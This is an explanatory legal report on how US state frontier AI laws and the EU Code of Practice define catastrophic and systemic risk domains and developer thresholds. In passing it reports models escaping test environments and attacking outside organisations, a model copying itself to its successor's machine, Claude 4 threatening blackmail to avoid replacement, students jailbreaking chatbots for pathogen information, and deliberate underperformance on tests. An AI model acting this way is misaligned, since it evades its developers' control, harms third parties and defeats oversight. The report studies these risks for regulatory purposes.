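# Risk domains that frontier AI laws and the EU Code of Practice require developers' thresholds to cover

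## What are risk domains, and which legal texts name them?

A risk domain is a kind of danger that a law or company policy identifies in advanced AI models, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Since 2025, three American states and the European Union have adopted texts that name risk domains and require or invite the largest AI developers to address them. All four texts rely on a safety framework, a document in which a developer describes how it checks its models for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them.

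When California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, its legislature noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The statute, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), made these frameworks mandatory. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and lists ten topics for developers to cover, including the thresholds at which they treat a model as potentially dangerous. Other topics include safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company.

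A developer usually builds the core of a framework by starting with a possible disaster and working out which capabilities a model would need in order to contribute to it. The developer then designs tests for those capabilities and decides in advance which results will trigger stronger safeguards or delay a release.

### Domain, threshold and harm floor

A risk domain is a category of danger that a developer must consider. In SB 53, for example, biological weapons fall within a domain that covers a model giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

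A capability threshold is a level of ability in the model. One developer might set it at the point where a model can lead someone with an undergraduate degree in biology through every step of making a known pathogen. It could measure this by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine; the gap between the two groups is the model's "uplift". Another developer might set its threshold at the point where the model speeds up the work of trained virologists. Both thresholds belong to the same domain, yet they could trigger safeguards at very different times. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but lets the developer choose the level.

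The harm floor is the minimum damage an incident must cause. Under the state laws, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. A foreseeable toxin release that would poison 40 people falls within the biological domain but below the floor. A bridge collapse that killed 500 people because engineers trusted a model's faulty calculations would exceed the floor but fall outside the definition, because no listed domain covers bad engineering advice.

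California's legislature set the risk domain and the harm floor, while the developer sets the capability threshold meant to connect them. A developer can test whether a model has crossed that threshold, but it can only estimate whether the capability would lead to more than 50 casualties, and two careful teams could reach different estimates. The statute does not define "expert-level", although the phrase sounds like a threshold.

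The EU text has developers set "systemic risk tiers" instead of specifying a casualty count as the harm floor. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the tiers are measurable levels of risk that help developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must include at least one tier that their models have not yet reached, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to the EU rules.

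### The four texts

The state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that develops one and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. "Catastrophic risk" covers harm above the floor that arises when a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists four "specified systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation.

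| Text | Who needs a framework | Framework duty starts | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | Large frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in the state | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law |
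| Illinois, SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; the state's emergency management agency administers the law |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter (published July 2025) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 August 2025, under the AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating with lawmakers over later changes, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026. The amendment adopted California's computing and revenue limits, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law goes further than those of the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues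 point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers must file a statement of their identity and ownership from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until 1 January 2028. As of early December 2026, California is therefore the only state with a framework duty in effect.

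Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. That seems right about their scope, because New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, and a company would gain little from writing one framework for New York and another for Ohio. A frontier developer below the revenue limit doesn't need a framework, but it must still publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.

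Each law gives legal force to a large frontier developer's own thresholds by requiring it to "comply with" the framework it publishes. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the RAISE amendment, allows the Attorney General to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and breaking one's own framework counts as a violation. Illinois has the same maximums. A company that ignores its own strict biological threshold therefore risks a penalty, while one that keeps to a lax threshold has at least complied with its own framework.

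### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU Code is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The obligations behind it come from the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

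Providers can show compliance with these duties by following the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed is adequate for the purpose. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign and adhere to the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety and security chapter contains the risk domains.

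Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must confirm their framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They do not have to publish the full framework, whereas developers in the American states must publish theirs, with redactions. Signatories must publish summaries only where these help to reduce risk.

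### Who has signed

In August 2025, Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 signatories. The largest AI developers and technology companies on it are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

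A company on the list of the Code's signatories may not have signed its safety chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that chapter is optional for companies that neither build models with systemic risk nor intend to. The Commission expects the chapter to be relevant to only a small number of providers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. Its statement, which appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), praised the part of the Code that promotes safety and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". For risk domains this partial signature is as good as a full one. xAI has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

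In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in August 2025 that Meta had refused to sign the Code. Meta was still missing from the list of signatories a year later. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either, though their absence does not mean they publicly refused.

A non-signatory whose model poses systemic risk must still meet Article 55. It has to make its own case that it has assessed and reduced the risks, without the legal certainty that signatories have, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. It is less clear how far a non-signatory's case may depart from the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer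 who represents model providers, interprets the AI Office as expecting companies either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code's list of domains applies to some extent even to companies that rejected the Code. The Commission's own wording is looser and refers only to "other means".

### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The new powers let the AI Office demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026),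 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with €10 billion in yearly turnover, 3% is €300 million, much more than the American penalties.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, the mildest of its tools. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies that received them.

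In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These incidents clearly fall within the cyberattack domain and, on most readings, loss of control. Both companies have signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires signatories always to assess these two domains.

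In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to a late November summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same newsletter carried an open letter in which civil society groups urged the EU to use its full range of powers. The groups also objected that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations.

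Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

It is also uncertain whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, because the models escaped from testing environments and the Act exempts research activities. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some legal experts doubt this. The argument for an exemption is weaker under the American laws, because all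 three states require a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models.

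## Which harms do the US state laws count as catastrophic?

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and each state's framework duties rest on that definition. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, a risk has to pass several tests before it counts. It must be "foreseeable and material". It must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. That activity must contribute materially to casualties or property losses above the harm floor, and the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. These are the definition's prongs:

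- **Weapons:** giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- **Autonomous crime:** carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- **Control:** evading the control of the developer or user.

Three exclusions then remove some risks that would otherwise qualify.

### Foreseeable, material and above the floor

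None of the laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence cases, foreseeable harm is harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated, and judges would probably start from that definition. "Material" is harder to interpret because the statutes give no probability. Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that its model will help someone kill 10,000 people, which equals ten expected deaths a year. One safety team might call the risk material because so many people could die, while another might dismiss it because the attack is so unlikely.

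The definition's list of activities is broad enough to cover models that a company hasn't released. "Storage" covers model weights on a server where a thief could copy them, and "use" covers the developer's own staff working with the model.

The developer's activity need not be the only or main cause of the harm. A terrorist group may have its own chemist, money and equipment, and still get one decisive step from a model. In the Illinois statute, "materially contribute to" applies to both the casualties and the $1 billion in damage, so a developer can't dismiss a property risk just because its model would be one cause among several. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, blurs this point by saying in its paraphrase that the activity must contribute to the casualties but "cause" the damage.

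The casualty threshold of "more than 50 people" means at least 51. It is most naturally read as counting deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack with 20 dead and 40 seriously injured would meet it. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an incident that injured 50 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment would meet neither threshold.

All three laws count intangible as well as tangible property, but none counts lost "value of equity". If a cyberattack cost a company $300 million in repairs and took $5 billion off its stock market value, only the $300 million would count.

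Levi and colleagues write that New York's law sets a minimum of 100 people, but the amended text in the New York State Senate's bill has "more than fifty people". They also write that the law sets a $100 million minimum for computing costs, which the amended text doesn't contain. They were probably describing the version of the RAISE Act that the 2026 amendment replaced.

"Single incident" has no definition either. The term requires the harm to come from one event but doesn't limit how long the harm can last. One release of a virus could kill people for months, and all those deaths would still arise from the release.

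### The three prongs

In the weapons prong, "expert-level" describes the help, regardless of who receives it. A model qualifies whether it leads a novice through an expert's procedure or advises a trained virologist as well as a senior colleague could. The prong covers "release" as well as creation, so it also applies to helping someone who already has a toxin spread it.

The help must come from a general-purpose model. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, used a 2022 experiment as its main example of chemical risk. Researchers modified a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A specialised system like that would not be a frontier model under SB 53, which requires broad training data and general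 outputs.

The autonomous crime prong applies only when there is "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The statutes do not specify whose oversight matters, and a criminal's seems to count as much as a developer's. On that reading, the prong would cover a theft if a gang told a model to steal from as many banks as it could and left it running, but not if the gang chose each target and approved each transfer, even if the banks lost the same amount.

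This leaves a large gap for cyberattacks. Hackers who use a model as a skilled assistant could do billions of dollars in damage without triggering this prong. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered such attacks. The same committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that the draft listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The weapons prong has no such condition, so it applies however closely a person directs the model.

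The short list of crimes includes murder but not careless killing. Murder normally requires intent or something close to it, so a court would have to decide what could stand in for intent when a program kills someone. If an unsupervised model ran a water plant badly and poisoned 60 people, a prosecutor probably would not charge a human operator with murder for the same conduct.

Fraud is not on the list either, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine includes it among the crimes in the Illinois law. The bill that the Illinois General Assembly sent to the Governor lists "theft, including theft by false pretense", the same wording as in the California and New York laws. The firm may have shortened this phrase to "fraud". Theft by false pretense means obtaining property by lying, which overlaps with fraud but is narrower. If a model forged safety inspections for a chemical plant and an explosion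 followed, the explosion would arise from deception but not necessarily from theft.

The control prong has the fewest conditions. The model need only evade "the control of its frontier developer or user", so escaping either party's control is enough, and no weapon or crime has to be involved. For example, if a model managing a regional power grid ignored its operator's command to stop and caused a blackout in which 60 hospital patients died, the incident would qualify even if no criminal statute covered what the model did.

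The Assembly committee's September analysis gives some idea of the behaviour legislators had in mind. In one experiment, a model due to be replaced inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. In another, Anthropic's Claude 4 learned that the engineer handling its replacement was having an affair, and indicated it would blackmail him. Both happened in research settings and hurt nobody. They are evidence of a capability, which is what a threshold measures, but the developer would still have to judge whether that capability could lead to harm above the floor.

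It is less clear whether the control prong covers jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's rules. The user has got around the developer's control, but it is doubtful that the model has evaded it. If a court decided that it had, the control prong would cover much of the human-directed hacking that the autonomous crime prong leaves out.

### The three exclusions

The first exclusion covers information a model outputs that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The public source can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

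The Assembly committee links the definition to marginal risk, the danger that models add to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. That idea came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill. The exclusion covers only information. If a model carries out a cyberattack with methods from a published hacking manual, the exclusion does not apply, because the risk comes from what the model does.

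The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation that used a frontier model would not count. It has no such exclusion for the activities of state or foreign governments. California's Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. For example, if a hospital's scheduling program uses a frontier model to write reminder emails, and a fault in the program's own code leads to deaths, those deaths do not count as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are small parts of other companies' products.

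### Thousands of small thefts

Suppose a model steals $6,000 from each of 200,000 bank accounts, for a total of $1.2 billion. This is theft without oversight, and bank deposits should count as intangible property. Whether the risk is catastrophic then depends on whether 200,000 thefts can be a "single incident".

The July draft of SB 53 used the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would clearly have covered the thefts. The legislature later cut this to "single incident". Courts often treat such deletions as deliberate, and the September analysis stresses that the harm "must arise from a single incident".

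On the other hand, the autonomous crime prong refers to "conduct", which can consist of many acts, and courts must construe California's law liberally to achieve its purposes. The outcome would probably depend mostly on the facts. Most people would call it a single incident if the model used one software flaw to empty accounts at one bank overnight, but not if it spent eight months deceiving the customers of 40 banks with different stories. In the second case, the deletion makes it hard to argue that the law counts the losses together.

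The distinction matters less when a developer is setting thresholds before release. A model that could steal $1.2 billion over eight months might well be able to steal it overnight, so the developer has good reason to treat the capability as potentially catastrophic either way. The distinction matters more after the thefts, because all three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A developer that regarded the thefts as separate incidents could conclude that it had no such harm to report.

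### A partly published pathogen recipe

In the second case, a user asks a model how to make a known virus. Textbooks describe most of the laboratory techniques. The model puts the steps in order, adapts them to the user's equipment and explains how to fix the stages that usually fail. We assume that this is expert-level help and that one release of the virus could kill more than 50 people.

A developer could apply the public information exclusion to each part of the recipe or to the recipe as a whole. If it goes part by part, it excludes the textbook techniques and must then ask whether the model's additions alone would contribute materially to the deaths. If it considers the whole recipe and nobody has published a similar set of instructions, the information is not available in "substantially similar form", and none of it is excluded.

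The Assembly committee's reasoning supports comparing whole recipes. It argued that a search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can "synthesize that information and guide a user". The word "form" in the exclusion also supports this reading, since it concerns how a source presents information as well as the facts themselves. The committee was describing a previously unknown pathogen, though, and the case is weaker for a known one. The exclusion would cover a model that merely repeated a published protocol, however deadly the protocol. It is also unclear whether a paywalled article, or a rare book in a university library, is "publicly accessible".

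Both approaches call for an uplift test in which the comparison group has textbooks as well as a search engine. The committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, identified four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for making them, and DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. In the committee's account, no comparison group attempted the task with a search engine alone. The exercise is therefore much stronger evidence of what chatbots would supply in 2023 than of how much they added to what the students could have found without them.

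### How far the three texts differ

The core definition has the same prongs, exclusions and treatment of equity in all three states. The differences that could affect a developer are in the surrounding provisions.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic |
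| Dangers named in the legislature's findings | AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control | None | The Act has no findings |
| Separate definition for whistleblowers | Yes, covering any foundation model | No | No |
| Express right to blame another party for the harm | No | Yes | No |

California's second definition is in the part of its Labor Code that protects employees who report dangers. It replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", a broader term with no minimum for computing power. A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore also protected when reporting dangers from a smaller model that the company's framework doesn't have to cover.

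New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for an alleged harm. The clause does not change what counts as a catastrophic risk, but it could matter in a dispute about a model's contribution to an attack.

### From the definition to a threshold

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to determine whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The prongs of the definition specify what counts as a catastrophic risk, and therefore what the thresholds must cover. Under the weapons prong, for example, the developer needs some way to recognise a model that could help a person make a nerve agent and kill more than 50 people in one attack.

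The framework must describe how the developer applies safeguards based on its catastrophic risk assessments, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the assessments and their results. It can be penalized for failing to publish "a compliant document" or for breaking its framework.

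It is less clear whether a framework needs a threshold for every prong. One argument for requiring them is that the words "any of the following" introduce the prongs, so each prong alone is enough to make a risk catastrophic. A developer that tests only for biological weapons therefore can't tell whether its model could pose such a risk through a cyberattack. The word "could" also sets a low bar for the capabilities a developer must look for. In addition, California's legislature found a need for "standardized" reporting, which would be difficult to achieve if each company chose which dangers to cover.

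Some readers have taken the prongs as a description of what frameworks address. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes frameworks as covering all three: CBRN attacks, crimes that a model commits on its own, and loss of control. The group was summarising the law to argue that transparency is not enough, and did not consider whether a developer could leave a prong out. In its September analysis, the California Assembly committee expected a framework to explain the developer's capability thresholds and whether the risks come from misuse or from a model evading control. That suggests a framework should address at least two kinds of danger, but not that it must set a threshold for each prong.

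The case against reading the laws to require new thresholds starts with the phrase "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". Read literally, it requires a company to describe only the thresholds it already has. A developer can also rely on the test of foreseeable and material risk. If it honestly concludes that its model has no realistic prospect of committing mass murder unsupervised, there is no catastrophic risk of that kind for a threshold to cover.

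The committee's synopsis supports this more permissive reading. It describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards and requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. The word "whether" implies that a developer may answer that it does not assess them. California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, though these analyses are not law.

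The drafting history does not settle whether legislators rejected separate thresholds. The committee's July amendments referred to tiered thresholds "for different dangerous capabilities" and required developers to describe what they would do "if each threshold is attained", as the July analysis shows. Legislators later removed both phrases. They may have done so to reject separate thresholds, but they also merged the definition of "dangerous capability" into that of catastrophic risk, which left the first phrase with nothing to refer to.

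The law firm client alerts from Davis Wright Tremaine, Levi and colleagues, and Morrison Foerster restate the threshold duty but do not discuss whether it applies to each prong separately. Morrison Foerster advises developers to check that the frameworks they prepared for California or New York are up to date, which suggests that it expects one set of thresholds to work in all three states.

The statutes probably don't require a separate threshold for every prong. For instance, a single threshold for autonomous action could cover both the autonomous crime and control prongs. A developer can probably also set a prong aside as immaterial if it explains why. Saying nothing about a prong is much riskier, because the developer then has no evident way to identify a risk that the definition plainly includes.

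A developer that omits a prong and explains why must still comply with all three laws' ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that calls a prong immaterial therefore needs evidence, and getting it will usually take some of the testing that a threshold would have required. The evidence also changes. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that an unsupervised cyberattack by its own models was too remote to matter, but that argument became much harder to make once OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face.

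Illinois may produce the first formal opinions on whether a developer needs a threshold for every prong. From 2028, independent auditors there must report whether each large frontier developer has "substantially complied" with the framework requirements, and describe any material deviations. If a developer has no threshold for one of the prongs, its auditor will have to decide whether that is a deviation.

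## Which risks must signatories of the EU Code always assess?

Signatories of the EU Code must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also define capability levels for each of these risks, whereas the American laws leave it unclear whether a developer needs a threshold for each kind of catastrophe they list.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to identify risks in two ways, both set out in Measure 2.1. They must search for systemic risks themselves, and they must also include the four risks named in the Code, whatever their search finds.

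Developers must then analyse every risk on the combined list in the same way. If a developer identifies a fifth risk, it has to write scenarios for that risk, test the model for it and decide whether the risk is acceptable, just as it would for cyberattacks.

### The open track

Signatories start their search for systemic risks with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These types come from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

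Under the Act's definition, the risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the businesses that build on its model to their customers.

The developer first lists risks that might be systemic. The Code gives many examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, harm to animals and non-consensual intimate images. The developer must also consider past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.

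It then analyses each candidate's characteristics and sources. Appendix 1.3 lists potential sources in three groups:

- **Capabilities**, such as long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research.
- **Propensities**, or tendencies, such as discriminatory bias, making things up and colluding with other AI systems.
- **Affordances and context**, such as access to tools, the number of users and how easily someone could strip out the model's safeguards.

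A source of risk is something that can contribute to a risk. Long-term planning, for example, harms nobody by itself but could make a model better at fraud and sabotage. The European Commission uses these sources to explain how the Code covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its guidance cites autonomy, planning, tool access, human oversight and interactions with other AI systems, though the Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary. Under this approach, a developer does not need to list "agent risk" separately, but it has to consider how autonomy changes the risks already on its list.

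Finally, the developer decides which candidates really are systemic. Only those go forward.

### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 defines the risks that skip this selection.

**CBRN** covers risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to begin working with such weapons or materials, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design and acquisition to release and use. Because the definition mentions accidents, it would also apply to a model whose advice led a legitimate laboratory to release a pathogen by mistake.

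**Loss of control** covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and a model creating or improving AI systems on its own. It doesn't specify any particular kind of damage.

**Cyber offence** covers risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, a model can add to the risk by lowering barriers for attackers or increasing their potential impact. The Code's examples are automatically finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, using them in live operations and scaling up attacks.

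**Harmful manipulation** covers risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a chatbot persuading one user to make a bad purchase does not count. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

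The Code's glossary treats the items listed after the word "includes" as a minimum. If a developer tests only whether its model could help a novice make a known toxin, its CBRN assessment is probably incomplete by that standard. The test covers barriers to entry, but not whether the model could help an experienced chemist make something far worse.

The definitions also leave some room for judgement, because a model must lower barriers "significantly" and cyberattacks must be large and sophisticated to count. A developer can use these words to argue that its model poses little CBRN or cyber risk, but it must make that argument in the assessment rather than use it to skip the assessment.

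### What specification adds

The tracks differ most in Measure 4.1, which governs how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For a specified risk, the developer must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The capability condition affects loss of control more than the other risks. The Code allows tiers to take a model's propensities into account, but only in addition to its capabilities. A developer that argues its model is safe because it shows no tendency to escape must therefore also say what the model could do if it tried, for example whether it could copy itself to an outside server and keep running there.

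If a new model passes the highest tier in the framework, the developer has to define another one above it, because the Code requires a tier that the model hasn't reached.

For a risk from the open track, a developer may use other criteria if tiers "are not suitable". Discrimination is a plausible case, because a weak model can be as biased as a strong one, so capability tiers would be a poor measure of the danger. A developer could instead require that the model's ratings of otherwise identical job applications from men and women differ by no more than a set amount.

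Under Measure 1.1, a developer that uses tiers must also outline in its framework the safeguards each tier would require. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. A developer that uses other criteria for an open-track risk does not have to make this estimate for that risk.

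| | Specified risk | Risk from the open track |
|---|---|---|
| How it gets on the list | Automatically | The developer concludes that it is systemic |
| Scenarios, evaluation and estimation | Required | Required once it is on the list |
| Test of acceptability | Capability tiers | Capability tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit |
| Safeguards outlined for each tier | Required | Required if the risk has tiers |
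| Forecast of passing the highest tier reached | Required | Required if the risk has tiers |

Signatories must now look for risks to fundamental rights, but a risk to privacy or equal treatment still has to qualify for the list, and may then face a looser test of acceptability. ALLAI, which took part in the drafting consultations, welcomed the final text for dropping an earlier split between "selected" and "other" risks. Its assessment, *GPAI Code of Practice*, concluded that the Code no longer treats risks to fundamental rights as secondary, which seems too generous given these remaining differences.

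The four risks also matter to companies that have not signed the Code. The European Commission suggests that these companies show they comply with the AI Act through a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with the Code's. A company that never assessed manipulation would have to explain the omission.

### Cyber offence, from scenario to release

Suppose a signatory is preparing to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Code always requires signatories to assess cyber offence, so the developer starts by writing scenarios of how that risk could materialise. In one scenario, a small criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that many European hospitals use, and locks 300 hospitals out of their patient records.

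The developer gathers information that does not depend on its own model. It might review past attacks on hospitals, study what rival models can do and interview security specialists. This work shapes the tests that follow.

The Code requires evaluations to use state-of-the-art methods and include some open-ended testing, in case the model has capabilities nobody thought to look for. Testers must also work hard to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation) and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

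The choice of scenario affects how demanding the tests are, because elicitation must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could manage. Matching amateurs takes less work than matching professional criminals. The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation in general, which limits how far a developer can weaken the tests this way, but a team that considers only weak attackers may still miss some risks.

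Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well. The Code excuses a developer that searched early and found nobody qualified, but the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code also exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different scenario. ALLAI objects that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. The exemption should be of little use for the model in this example, because its skill at finding flaws has increased.

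Once it has the results, the developer models the steps between the capability and the harm: finding the flaw, writing the exploit, getting into the hospitals' networks and spreading between them. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this is a major advance, because companies had typically just compared test results with capability thresholds. The size of the advance will depend on how precise the estimates are, since the Code accepts either a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate".

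The developer now compares the model with its tiers and adds a safety margin. Suppose its third cyber tier begins when a model can take over a simulated company network, without human help, in half of its attempts, and this model succeeds in 42%. With a margin of ten percentage points, the developer treats the model as having reached the third tier and needs a fourth tier above it. The Code requires an appropriate margin but does not fix its size. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, tests that understate the model's ability, and safeguards that attackers might get around.

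A developer may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier. The framework already describes the safeguards for the third tier, which might include blocking requests for working exploits and reserving the full model for vetted security firms. The developer must judge whether the risk remaining with those safeguards in place and the model's overall risk are both acceptable. If either is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the identification, analysis and decision.

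Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competition, but some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let a developer accept more risk if a rival has deployed a potentially unsafe system. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

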